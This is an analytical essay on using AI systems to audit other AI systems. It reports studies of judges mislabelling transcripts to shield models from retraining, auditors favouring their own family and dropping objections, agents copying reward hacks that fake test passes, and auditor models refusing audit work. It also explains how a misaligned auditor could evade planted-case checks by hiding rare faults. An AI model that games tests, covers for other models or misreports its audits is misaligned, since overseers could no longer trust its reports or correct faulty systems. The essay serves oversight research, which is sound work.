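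The replication describes the peer's record but not its developer, so its results don't show whether models protect their own developer's systems more. But if models from six developers are all reluctant to cause harm, switching to an auditor from a different one won't solve the problem. An overseer might do better not to tell the auditor what its grade will trigger.

### Wrong labels in a good cause

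Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, tested how much these consequences matter. Their judges read 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused, on ethical grounds, an instruction to help either with experiments meant to distress AI models or with maintaining a surveillance system. Each judge only had to decide whether the model had followed its operator's instructions, so "non-compliant" was always the correct label. The researchers told each judge that its own developer would use transcripts with that label to discourage similar behaviour in future models.

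Five Claude judges gave the wrong label in 62% to 86% of calls, while GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6 did so in 1% to 14%. When the researchers reversed the consequence, so that "compliant" became the label that would count against a transcript, Claude Opus 4.8's error rate fell from 74% to 3%. The transcripts were the same, so the stated consequence must have caused most of its errors.

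The researchers found the same pattern when they asked Petri's auditor to label the model it had just audited. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the wrong label in all ten runs and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in seven of ten, while GPT-5.4 made no errors. In one run, Opus 4.6 accurately described the refusal in its report and then labelled the model compliant. Someone who read the whole report would notice the contradiction, but it would be lost if a program collected only the labels.

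The Claude judges may have been protecting a principle, although the result looks like favouritism towards their own model family. The researchers chose transcripts about matters that Claude models often treat as morally important, and every refusal came from Claude. They didn't test a GPT model that refused for the same reasons, or a refusal over something that GPT models treat as more important than Claude does. An auditor from any other developer should help if the judges were favouring their own family. If they were protecting a principle, an outside auditor would help only where its principles differ, and those principles might distort its labels in other cases.

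Clearer instructions also helped. With a stricter definition of compliance, Claude Mythos Preview's error rate fell from 86% to 7%, although the model gave no usable label in 76% of calls, mostly because it refused. A refusal is much less harmful than a wrong label, because the overseer can see it and ask someone else.

### Kindness towards the same family

*Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) measured a milder tendency called welfare regard, or acting as if another's benefit or harm matters for its own sake. It tested five models in seven simulated work settings. In one, a manager could comfort a subagent after a reviewer insulted it. In another, an agent could give up its place in a queue for computing time so that a coworker could make progress.

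Claude Opus 4.8 showed regard in 48% of cases when the recipient was a Claude model and 36% when it was not. Gemini 3.1 Pro also favoured its own family, while Grok 4.3 treated other Grok models worse than models from other families. Averaged over the settings, the gap between a model's own family and others was at most 13 percentage points.

Some of the individual gaps are not robust. In one setting, a monitor decided whether to step in when one agent was abusing another. As the monitor, Claude intervened in 85% of cases when the victim had the same model name as Claude, compared with 63% when the victim had a different name. When the researchers repeated this with more cases, the difference shrank from 22 percentage points to 3. In most settings, models showed no general tendency to favour copies of themselves.

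The researchers also tested whether Claude responds to a recipient's real model or to the name it is given. Claude managed a budget, and another agent asked it for $1,987. To give the money, Claude had to leave something on its own list unbought. The researchers varied both the agent's real model and the name Claude saw. The table shows how often Claude gave the money, based on 80 sessions for each figure.

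| Agent's real model | Shown to Claude as Claude Opus 4.8 | Shown to Claude as GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 58.8% | 15.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 51.3% | 26.3% |

The auditee's name had a large effect, but which model it really was had no significant effect. An overseer could therefore remove much of this bias by hiding the name, as with favouritism in scoring text. However, an auditee might also get better treatment by falsely claiming to belong to the auditor's family.

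In a further run of this test, Claude sometimes reasoned that a copy of itself was not a real competitor. The copy in the earlier example of an auditor's incentives kept quiet for a similar reason, because the auditee's gain was also its own. But helping a colleague buy supplies is very different from hiding its misconduct. None of the recipients in the main settings was accused of anything, and a model could comfort a colleague and still report it. Cassel and colleagues caution that nobody has established a link between welfare regard and collusion in current models. They also can't rule out more ordinary motives, such as general helpfulness or an aversion to anything that looks like harm.

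Other models may not react to similarity as Claude does. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) had nine models play the prisoner's dilemma and told each model how similar its partner was. In this game, each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if they cooperate than if they betray each other. The effect of similarity varied greatly between models, and Gemini and Grok cooperated even when told only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable. Cooperation based on similarity became much harder with more than two players, which fits davidad's view that large groups are safer than pairs.

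### Cheats that spread

Agents can also undermine an overseer by copying each other's misbehaviour, without meaning to protect anyone. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade code written just to satisfy the test. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, they could read their teammates' earlier code and see whether an automatic check had accepted it. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

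Vaid offers two explanations for the copying: the label made the cheat seem permitted, and the code showed agents how to do it. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when an added line told agents that an audit had reversed the acceptance. Permission therefore matters, but most agents still copied the cheat without it.

One of the experiments included an AI reviewer that ran on the same OpenAI model as the workers, GPT-5.6 Luna. The reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats. Of the 172 workers that then saw the cheat in the record, 59 cheated too, even though nearly all the cheats were labeled "rejected". The reviewer's rejections are evidence against the idea that a model will automatically cover for its copies, but it only had to read short programs and had no reason to think that a rejection would harm anyone.

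The first 14 of Vaid's 17 experiments used only GPT-5.6 Luna. Vaid later showed an accepted cheat to other models, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases instead of copying the cheat. None of the experiments put agents from different developers in the same live team.

Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, tested whether cheating can spread between models from different developers. They trained agents based on Alibaba's Qwen and Google's Gemma until the agents learned to cheat on programming tests. They then gave other models ten reference programs, which one of these agents had written for other tasks and which had passed the tests. The table shows how often each model cheated in its own code.

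| Model given the programs | After programs from the Qwen agent | After programs from the Gemma agent |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.9% | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.5% | 14.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 40.9% | 15.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17.4% | 12.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | 0.0% |

Having the same developer made little visible difference. Google's Gemini copied the Qwen agent, based on Alibaba's model, five times as often as the Gemma agent, based on Google's own, probably because the two agents used different tricks. The Qwen agent added a settings file that made failed tests look like passes, and such files are common in honest projects. The Gemma agent's code stopped the test program early with a signal of success, which looks out of place. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, the model behind the Qwen agent, almost never copied that agent, possibly because the model wasn't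 capable enough.

The two studies also suggest different answers about which developer's models resist cheating. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat in Vaid's test, but Claude Opus 4.7 copied more often than any other model in the table. A company choosing an auditor would need results for the exact model and task.

Cheating can spread like this without researchers planting it. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a swarm in which one agent learned to redefine a theorem's symbols so the theorem became trivially true. The platform automatically added every accepted proof to a shared library, so agents looking there for good techniques found fraudulent proofs. An auditor that learned from past approved work could pick up bad standards in the same way.

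In some of Hu and colleagues' chains of agents, the copied code gained more frequent and more persuasive justifications as it passed from one agent to the next. An auditor that read the last version would see a much better justification than the first agent gave.

### Letting the auditee explain itself

*Who Audits the Auditors?*, a post by Krishnan on the blog Strange Loop Canon, describes an experiment on whether such explanations can sway an auditor. The 150 cases involved purchasing decisions, requests for exceptions to access rules, and disclosures about a model's weaknesses. In each, the auditee had some evidence for its decision but not enough to satisfy the policy. The auditor gave a private first verdict. In most versions, the auditee then replied, and the auditor gave a final verdict.

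When the auditee couldn't reply, the auditor wrongly approved none of 25 cases. When the auditee could reply, the auditor dropped a correct objection and gave approval in 12% of cases, although the auditee had supplied no new evidence. These approvals often came with caveats. In one example, the auditee admitted that the record didn't prove its main claim but argued that disclosure and later testing would be enough.

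The difference is suggestive but not conclusive. If the true rate without a reply were also 12%, an auditor would make no errors in 25 cases about 4% of the time (0.88²⁵). The cases were borderline by design, so a reasonable auditor might sometimes change its mind when the same facts are put differently.

Developers train models to be helpful and agreeable, so an auditor may be giving way to a polite, confident reply as it would to a user. That would explain the failures without collusion. METR's analysis agents made a similar mistake when they accepted an attacker's excuses for the malicious pull request. The post doesn't name the models, so we can't tell whether an auditor from a different developer would resist better. A reminder to stay independent and rely on evidence reduced the failure rate from 12% to 4%. The remaining failures were all in the cases about disclosing a model's weaknesses,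 especially when the auditee could read the auditor's full reasoning and tailor its reply to the auditor's specific doubt.

Krishnan considers letting an auditor withdraw an objection only if the auditee supplies evidence that answers it or the auditor explains why it no longer matters. But strict rules would require people to foresee every kind of legitimate correction. A company could instead keep the first verdict and have a person review the case whenever the auditor changes it.

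### Measuring collusion by its results

Agents that talk about colluding don't always do it, and agents that collude may not talk about it. Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *COLOSSEUM*, therefore measured both messages and results. Teams of agents had to schedule meetings, share out software work or transfer hospital patients. The researchers gave two agents in each team a private channel and called them the coalition. They then calculated each agent's regret, which is how much better it could have done by choosing differently while everyone else's choices stayed the same:

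coalition advantage = average regret outside the coalition − average regret inside it

If outsiders have an average regret of 0.30 and the coalition's two members average 0.10, the coalition's advantage is 0.20. A separate AI judge read the messages and scored them from 0 to 5 for collusion.

With no instruction to collude, the private channel raised the coalition's advantage for 11 of 19 models but raised the judge's score by at least one point for only two. When the researchers told the pair to maximise their joint reward, both counts rose to 15. Models with a larger coalition advantage did not tend to have higher judge scores, so reading the messages was a poor guide to the results. The researchers also saw "collusion on paper", in which agents planned to collude but often acted normally.

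The advantage rose for 11 of the 19 models, which is weak evidence of spontaneous collusion. If the channel had no effect, random variation would still raise the advantage for about half the models. Even a real increase could come from the extra chance to communicate rather than from secrecy.

In an audit, this approach would measure how much misbehaviour the auditor and auditee together let through. It would catch cooperation that leaves no suspicious messages, but it couldn't distinguish collusion from shared error.

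Looking inside the models might help detect collusion, but *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (2026) identifies a flaw in the usual tests of this method. Only the colluding agents are instructed to collude, so a detector may seem to detect collusion when it only detects the instruction. The researchers therefore added agents that received the same instruction and refused. They also trained the goal of colluding into some models, so that no prompt mentioned it. An undeclared agreement between a real auditor and auditee would also involve no instruction to detect.

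Nakamura and colleagues mostly built each team from copies of one model, and leave mixed teams to future work.

### Pairs from one developer and from two

The experiment by Lynch and colleagues is the best evidence that a different developer helps, because outside judges made far fewer errors on Claude's refusals. Vaid's reviewer is the best evidence that sharing a model doesn't have to lead to a cover-up. The agents in the Hugging Face attack helped each other on a much larger scale, but they all came from OpenAI, so the attack provides no comparison between developers.

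None of these experiments varies the developers of both auditor and auditee while giving the auditor a real offence to hide. Cassel and colleagues' method of comparing pairs would suit such a test. Five auditors and five auditees would make 25 pairs, five of which match. The matching pairs could look collusive just because one auditor is lenient with everyone or one auditee's offences are hard to spot. The researchers dealt with the equivalent problem by considering all 120 ways of pairing the models, including with themselves, so that each appears once in each role. Leniency then affects every arrangement equally, so the arrangements differ only in which models are paired.

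An experiment could separate protection from shared error by telling half the auditors that a bad report would get the audited model retrained. Suppose auditors miss 30% of offences by their own developer's models without this warning and 45% with it, while for other developers' models they miss 20% and 25%. The warning would raise the miss rate by 15 percentage points for models from the same developer and by 5 points for the others. The 5 points would reflect a general reluctance to cause harm, and the additional 10 would be extra protection for models from the auditor's own developer. The 10-point gap between the two groups of models without the warning could come from shared error or ordinary favouritism.

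## Does the auditor itself have to be aligned?

A misaligned auditee can escape an audit in two ways. The auditor may also be misaligned and keep quiet, or it may be sound (not misaligned) and miss the fault. The chance that an audit lets a misaligned system through is therefore:

(chance that both are misaligned × chance that a misaligned auditor keeps quiet) + (chance that only the auditee is misaligned × chance that a sound auditor misses the fault)

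Suppose each developer's system has the same chance, p, of being misaligned. The table shows the chance that both are.

| p | Independent | Correlation of 0.39 | Always fail together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.045 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.9 |

The middle column puts the 0.39 correlation that Kohli found between judges' errors into the earlier formula for joint misses, purely as an illustration.

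Suppose each system has a probability p of being misaligned. When p is 0.1, full independence cuts the risk that both are misaligned from 10 in 100 to 1 in 100. When p is 0.9, it cuts that risk only from 90 in 100 to 81 in 100. The absolute gain is the same, but the proportional gain is much larger when alignment usually succeeds. Even a moderate correlation also reduces the proportional gain most when p is low. At p = 0.1, a correlation of 0.39 means that a second developer cuts the joint risk by a factor of about two instead of ten.

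Developers may also differ in how well they align their systems. Suppose the auditee has a 50% chance of being misaligned. If an independent auditor has a 40% chance, there is a 20% chance that both are misaligned. If another auditor has only a 10% chance, the chance that both are misaligned is at most 10%, however strongly its failures correlate with the auditee's. An overseer choosing between these auditors would do better with the second, even if it is less independent.

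Even an aligned auditor can miss misalignment. Suppose the auditor and the system it audits are each misaligned with probability p, independently of each other. Suppose also that an aligned auditor misses 20% of misaligned systems and a misaligned auditor never reports any. At p = 0.1, 2.8% of audits let a misaligned system through. Misses by aligned auditors account for 1.8 of those percentage points, so a more skilful auditor would help a lot. At p = 0.9, the total is 82.8%, and such misses still account for only 1.8 points.

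All of this assumes that a misaligned auditor never reports anything. If overseers could get it to report half the time, the 82.8% would fall to about 42%, a much bigger improvement than independence gives at that level of p. So if alignment usually fails, the value of AI auditing depends mainly on whether overseers can get honest reports from systems they don't trust.

### Honest reports from an untrusted auditor

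In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, Drexler argues that safeguards against collusion, such as narrow jobs and competing critics, can make a group of AI systems trustworthy even if no single one deserves trust. His arrangement still makes use of whatever imperfect alignment each system has, and he calls further progress on alignment "extraordinarily important", partly because better-aligned AI is more useful.

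There is good evidence that incentives can make human auditors more honest. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with environmental auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. Under the usual system, each industrial plant chose and paid its own auditor. Audits often cost less than taking the measurements, which suggests that many auditors never took them. The emissions they reported clustered just below the legal limit, while true emissions were typically higher.

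For 233 of the 473 plants in the study, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and had outside experts recheck 20% of their visits. In the second year, these auditors also earned a bonus for accuracy. Their reports became much more accurate, and the plants they audited cut their pollution. In a separate part of the project, the researchers increased government inspections from about two to four a year. That led to more citations but, in a preliminary analysis, no significant fall in pollution.

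The reform worked through pay and rechecking, without screening auditors for honesty. But the auditors wanted money, and people know much less about what a misaligned AI wants. Rechecking was also simple, because a second team could take another reading at the same chimney.

### Findings that people can check

Some of an AI auditor's findings are easy to recheck. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, distinguish crisp tasks, where people can verify success and experts reliably agree, from fuzzy ones, where reasonable experts may disagree. "The agent rewrote a test at step 612" is a crisp finding. The payroll company can confirm it from the transcript, so it doesn't matter whether the auditor is aligned. Karnofsky is hopeful for a similar reason in *High-level hopes for AI alignment*. In his analogy, an eight-year-old oversees adults, and if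 the adults criticise one another, the child may only need to verify basic factual claims.

Checkable evidence also protects sound systems from false accusations. If two systems each have probability p of being misaligned, the chance that only the auditor is misaligned equals the chance that only the auditee is. Suppose that sound auditors accuse every misaligned system and no sound ones, while misaligned auditors accuse every sound system and protect every misaligned one. Then half of all accusations are false, whatever the value of p and however strongly misalignment in the two systems is correlated. An overseer who has only the auditor's word therefore has even odds of withdrawing the wrong system.

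A report that nothing is wrong is much harder to check than a report of a problem, because it points to no particular step. An auditor can also mislead people with genuine evidence. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a company that recorded the contents of thousands of public web addresses. In 74 cases the recording stopped at exactly the maximum size its software could read, so these records, though authentic, probably covered only the beginning of each page. They propose that every important record state whether the observation finished, what it was drawn from and what was left out. An auditor could still skip the 30 worst steps of a 900-step transcript, but it would have to either admit the gap or make a false statement that people could check.

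### Planted test cases

Overseers can also measure how often an auditor wrongly reports that all is well, by testing it on cases where they already know the answer. The economist David Rahman's *But Who will Monitor the Monitor?* (2010) explains why this works. In its example, Ann owns a restaurant and hires Bob to compare the till with the bills every night, because she is too busy to check them herself. Bob has no reason to count if she pays him the same whatever he says, and if she pays a bonus for reporting a mismatch, he will report one without counting.

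Ann solves this by secretly taking money from the till on some nights. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on the other nights only if he reports none. Bob has to count the money to know which answer will earn his wage.

The reward for a correct answer has to be larger when that answer is rarer, or the auditor could do well by always giving the common one. Suppose an overseer plants faults in 5% of a set of otherwise clean transcripts. Under Rahman's scheme, a correct "no fault" earns 1 ÷ 0.95, or about 1.05, and a correct "fault" earns 1 ÷ 0.05, or 20. An auditor that always gives the same answer, whether "fault" or "no fault", earns an average of 1 per transcript. One that reads every transcript carefully earns an average of 2, so it gains from reading as long as it values the effort saved by not reading at less than 1 per transcript.

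Organisations already test people with planted cases. Airport inspectors in the United States sometimes see fake images of bombs on their X-ray screens. Police departments have left wallets of marked money near officers to see whether the officers would hand them in. Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, mixes images whose quality is already known into the work.

Rahman acknowledges that his scheme is vulnerable to collusion, because a worker who has been told to misbehave as a test could warn the monitor. An AI agent could do so unintentionally by mentioning its instructions in its reasoning, as METR's sandbagging agents often did.

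### What a capable misaligned auditor could still do

A misaligned auditor doesn't need a warning if it can recognise planted cases by itself. Suppose it reports only the faults it believes are planted, and it recognises 90% of the planted faults but mistakes 10% of the real ones for planted. The overseer would measure a miss rate of 10%, which an honest auditor might also have, but the true miss rate for real faults would be 90%. Overseers could make planted cases harder to recognise by basing them on real faults that people have already confirmed, though this leaves out any kind of fault that nobody has caught yet.

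An auditor could also hide so few faults that tests wouldn't expose it. If it hid 1% of faults at random and otherwise made no mistakes, an overseer would need about 300 planted faults to have a 95% chance of seeing it miss at least one. If honest auditors already miss 10%, the overseer would need several thousand planted faults to notice that the rate had risen to 11%.

These weaknesses give some support to the view that an auditor has to be aligned. *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that if people can't get one AI to do good work, adding more is unlikely to help. It compares human overseers to a few children governing a city of sociopaths. The children can reward informers from a chest of treasure, but only until the sociopaths can take the chest.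 It also asks whether AI monitors could be smart enough to understand every trick and still "dumb enough" that people needn't fear betrayal.

The argument is about systems that could seize control, so it carries less weight when the stakes are low, as with an auditor that reads payroll code and has no such opportunity. According to the same page, misaligned systems would look hardest for ways to collude when people were close to building an aligned superintelligence, because that would be their last chance to take control. This is an extreme case of the earlier calculation of what an auditor gains by staying silent. Pay and planted cases could therefore work well for years in ordinary audits and then fail in the most important one.

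### Why deterrence can weaken auditing

Even without high stakes, the incentives of the two systems interact. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models a solver that answers questions and an auditor that decides whether to check each answer. The solver gets some benefit from misbehaving (the temptation), because ordinary training can reward a persuasive wrong answer. If the auditor checks a bad answer, the solver receives a penalty. The auditor earns a reward for each bad answer it catches, but loses some reward for every check and loses more if the answer was fine. An "incentive" here just means that training makes a behaviour more likely, so neither model has to think about rewards.

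The two are in balance when neither would gain by changing its behaviour:

share of answers checked = temptation ÷ penalty

share of good answers = (catch reward − cost of a check) ÷ (catch reward + cost of a false alarm)

Suppose the temptation is 2, the penalty 10, the catch reward 10, the cost of a check 1 and the cost of a false alarm 2. The auditor then checks 20% of answers, and 75% of answers are good. If the developer doubles the penalty to 20, the auditor checks only 10% of answers, and the share of good answers stays at 75%. To improve the solver's behaviour, the developer has to change the auditor's rewards. For example, doubling the catch reward to 20 raises the share of good answers to 86%.

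This happens because the auditor gains from checking only when there is misbehaviour to catch. If the solver always behaved well, checking would lower the auditor's reward, so the auditor would learn to stop, and the solver would again gain by misbehaving. Training may never settle at the balance point, so Agarwal and colleagues let a separate program keep adjusting the rewards.

They tested the idea by training two copies of a small coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, one as a solver and the other as an auditor. The solver either wrote a program or declined, and the auditor could write a test meant to expose a bug. The program in charge of rewards chose among eight sets of rewards. With these adaptive rewards, the share of attempts in which the solver submitted a wrong program fell from 61.9% to 28.6% over 80 rounds. With fixed rewards, or with the solver trained alone, the share ended between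 about 60% and 62%. On LiveCodeBench, a separate set of programming tasks, it was 56.75% with adaptive rewards and 84% with a simple fixed reward.

Part of the improvement came from answering less often. On LiveCodeBench, the solver trained with adaptive rewards declined many more tasks and solved fewer overall than the one trained with the simple fixed reward. Agarwal and colleagues ran each version only once. Nobody had given either model a hidden aim, so the experiment supports paying attention to the auditor's rewards but didn't test whether rewards would control a misaligned auditor.

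They also propose a safeguard against an auditor that stays silent about faults. A judge, such as a person, reviews every flagged answer and a random sample of the unflagged ones, and training penalises the auditor for any miss that the review exposes. If the judge reviews 5% of unflagged answers and recognises every fault, an auditor that hides 20 faults has a 64% chance of being caught, compared with 5% for an auditor that hides only one. Random review is therefore much better at exposing an auditor that regularly hides faults than one that hides a single decisive fault.

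### Who audits the auditor?

Random review works only if the judge is reliable, and an AI judge might need an auditor of its own. If every auditor needs another auditor, the chain never ends. The economist Leonid Hurwicz discussed this problem in his Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (2007). The Roman poet Juvenal had raised it long before, suggesting that guarding wives was pointless because nobody could trust the guards.

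Hurwicz describes several ways to end it. Some people are honest and have the power to make others behave. Voters can remove corrupt officials and have good reason to, because they suffer from the corruption. Self-interest can also be enough. In one of his examples, members of an agency took bribes and passed a share up to their supervisors, who passed a share to theirs. Higher judicial officials ended this with a sting operation, which also advanced their own careers.

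People who rely on AI audits are in a similar position to the voters. They may be unable to repeat an audit, but they can replace an auditor if disasters keep happening after it reports no problems. Replacing it is too late if the first disaster is irreversible.

Hurwicz also imagines three guards in a circle. One watches the treasure, a second watches the first, a third watches the second, and the first also watches the third. The circle works if being watched is enough to keep a guard honest, which is a strong assumption. Three developers could arrange their systems in a similar circle, each auditing the next. If each system independently had probability p of being misaligned, all three would be misaligned 0.1% of the time at p = 0.1, 12.5% at p = 0.5 and 73% at p = 0.9. Two systems that audit each other can agree not to report each other's problems, but in a circle of three no system audits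 its own auditor, so such an agreement would need all three. A misaligned auditor could still falsely accuse an aligned system, and people would have to settle the dispute by looking at the evidence.

Rahman gives a different reason why the chain can end. If nobody could tell a monitor's slacking apart from real monitoring, whatever the workers did, it must catch the workers just as well, so the owner has no reason to care. Likewise, if an auditor's reports would match a sound auditor's in every situation, its hidden aims don't matter for the audit. But testing every situation is difficult. As Bowkis and colleagues point out, overseers can't safely put an advanced AI where it could do serious harm and watch what happens, so they can't test the auditor where its aims would matter most.

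The chain of assessments gets longer when each generation of AI helps to assess the next. Bowkis and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute examine a plan in which one generation of agents produces the evidence that the next isn't scheming, meaning pursuing a hidden objective. The plan works only if the first generation isn't scheming and every later assessment is right. If each assessment had an independent 95% chance of being right, the chance of ten in a row being right would be about 60%.

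Their main concern is that the assessments could be badly wrong even if no agent schemes. Training on human approval removes only the errors that people notice. An AI researcher may also make mistakes that human reviewers wouldn't think to look for, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test to the model being tested. And if many experiments share the same flaw, an agent that treats them as independent evidence will be far too confident in its conclusion. An aligned auditor could make any of these mistakes, so alignment is not enough to make an audit reliable.

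If the auditor must itself be audited, an overseer can shorten the chain of audits by choosing an older or weaker auditor that people understand better, but it may miss more problems.

### Why not give the trusted system the work?

If a company trusts one AI system to audit another, it could have the trusted system do the other's work instead. Suppose a new model has a 50% chance of being misaligned and a trusted one has a 10% chance, independently. Suppose also that both can do the work, that an aligned auditor misses 20% of misaligned systems, and that a misaligned auditor never reports them.

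| Who does the work | Who audits | Chance that a misaligned worker escapes |
|---|---|---|
| New model | Trusted model | 14% |
| Trusted model | Nobody | 10% |
| Trusted model | New model | 6% |

Having the trusted model do the work without an audit is safer than having it audit the new model's work, because even a sound auditor misses some faults. The safest arrangement is for the trusted model to do the work and the new model to audit it. If two systems are equally skilled, it is always better to give the work to the one less likely to be misaligned. However, the new model might make many false accusations, so this arrangement also depends on people being able to check its findings.

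A trusted auditor is therefore most useful when it can't do a task as well as the system it audits but can still check the result. In an audit before release, the trusted model can't replace the new one, because the developer wants to know whether the new model itself is safe to use.

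## What would an audit across developers require in practice?

In June and July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran safety tests on the other's released models, and both published the results in August. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 through the public API, which customers use to send requests to a model (OpenAI, 2025). Each company relaxed some of the safeguards outside its models because they would have interfered with the tests.

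OpenAI found that the Claude models were the best at following a developer's standing instructions when a user's request conflicted with them. The Claude models were worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its safety training. In tests of whether models make up facts, Claude declined to answer up to 70% of the time. In Anthropic's tests, OpenAI's o3 did better than Claude Opus 4 on most measures of alignment, according to the summary *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini more readily helped with misuse, for example by explaining how to make drugs. Neither company found a seriously misaligned model.

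OpenAI and Anthropic each published some results that favoured the other, so there is little sign that either favoured its own models. But the comparisons were rough. In one test, OpenAI gave Claude prompts that people had already used to make particular OpenAI models break their instructions. Claude may have done well because nobody had searched for its weaknesses. In one jailbreak test, the Claude models matched o3 only after OpenAI allowed for mistakes by its automated grader.

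The exchange covered only models already available to the public. Nearly all the agents that attacked Hugging Face a year later ran on an unreleased research model, which tests on these terms would not have included. OpenAI had also launched GPT-5 before the results came out.

Briefly's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* reports that Anthropic revoked OpenAI's special access shortly after their joint alignment tests, in a dispute over terms of use. The companies later nearly agreed to stress-test each other's AI, according to The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*.

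An audit through an intermediary may be easier to arrange. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists evaluations of both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, done in partnership with their developers. An organisation that both companies trust could use one company's model to audit the other's, without either company's staff seeing the other's secrets.

### What a competitor would have to see

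One of OpenAI's examples shows why an auditor needs to see the reasoning of the model it audits. Claude Opus 4 had instructions to guard a password and return nothing to anyone who didn't know it. A user told it to repeat all its instructions. Claude's reasoning identified this as a trick and concluded that it should return nothing, but its answer quoted the password while explaining that decision. An auditor who saw only the answer might conclude that Claude had failed to detect the trick, when it had detected it and then made a careless mistake.

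Developers have good reason to hide this text from competitors, who could train their own models on it. An audit that also examined activations or training data would reveal more about how the model works.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a set of commitments that developers can sign, covers access for independent evaluators. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists what signatories should provide, including activations, chains of thought and the model version with the fewest safety restrictions. Signatories also agree not to store or analyse the evaluators' test material without permission. Without this commitment, a developer could learn what the tests measure and train its next model to pass them.

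A company that uses a competitor's model as its auditor risks putting its own confidential transcripts on the competitor's servers. It can avoid this by running a downloadable model on its own servers, but the best downloadable models are weaker than the leading closed ones.

Embedded evaluators, who are outsiders working inside a developer, raise similar concerns. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI worry that these evaluators could take secrets to competitors. One proposal is for company employees to watch them work. Another is to bar an evaluator embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. The second proposal would protect secrets, but it would also stop evaluators from working at two companies at once, which would put them in the best position to compare the companies' models.

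Competition law, which was used to punish Europe's truck makers, also complicates audits across developers because it restricts what competitors may agree with one another. The Information's *Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have discussed creating a standards body together, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to coordinate on testing and auditing. Sharing safety test results looks fairly easy to defend, but an agreement to delay any model that failed a shared test would be harder to defend, as would a standard that only the largest companies could afford to meet.

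### Who decides what becomes public

An audit can find a serious problem without the public ever learning about it. In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. But two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish.

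The companies' position changed during the talks. Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both wanted strict control over publication until at least October 5, and that Anthropic seemed to have dropped this demand in talks with some evaluators by October 8. Both companies dispute parts of this account. Anthropic replied that evaluators it has worked with before decide their own methods, findings and publications, but that it keeps a right to review and approve reports by new evaluators while they learn how its models work. OpenAI said that it does not want to approve whole reports, that it usually removes secret details, and that evaluators can disclose when it has made large cuts.

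Trade secrets are a reasonable concern, but they can be hard to separate from safety findings. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that information companies regard as crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to judging a model's risk. For example, an auditor might discover that a training method taught a model to deceive. If the developer called the method a secret, the report would omit the explanation that other developers most need.

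METR investigated OpenAI under terms like these. Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026) reports that OpenAI could remove non-public information, and that the investigators changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their report after the company commented on it. They also said that the report omitted nothing relevant to their conclusions apart from the exclusions they identified. Identifying exclusions is much more useful to readers than making cuts silently, although a change of emphasis can't be marked the way a deletion can.

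A right to block whole reports would distort the overall picture more. Suppose outside auditors examine ten models and find serious problems in four. If developers block two of those four reports, only two of the eight published reports describe serious problems. The apparent rate is then 25% instead of 40%, even though every published report is accurate. Listing audits publicly before they start would at least show that two reports were missing.

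### Auditors that refuse the work

An auditing model may also refuse to do the audit. When Hall and Thompson reran METR's test of AI auditors, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 refused to classify the transcripts. Hall and Thompson suspect that the models would have complied with a reworded prompt, but they kept their prompt close to METR's so that the results would be comparable. An overseer therefore can't assume that a capable model will cooperate, though the refusals don't show that these models are unable to audit.

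An overseer can see when an auditor refuses to read a transcript, but refusals may be most common on the transcripts that matter most. Commercial models' safeguards kept Hugging Face from analysing logs that contained real attack code, which an investigator of a hack needs to read. Suppose an auditor receives ten bad transcripts, refuses to read five, and catches four of the other five. An overseer who leaves out the refusals will report a detection rate of 80%, but the auditor has caught only 40% of the bad transcripts.

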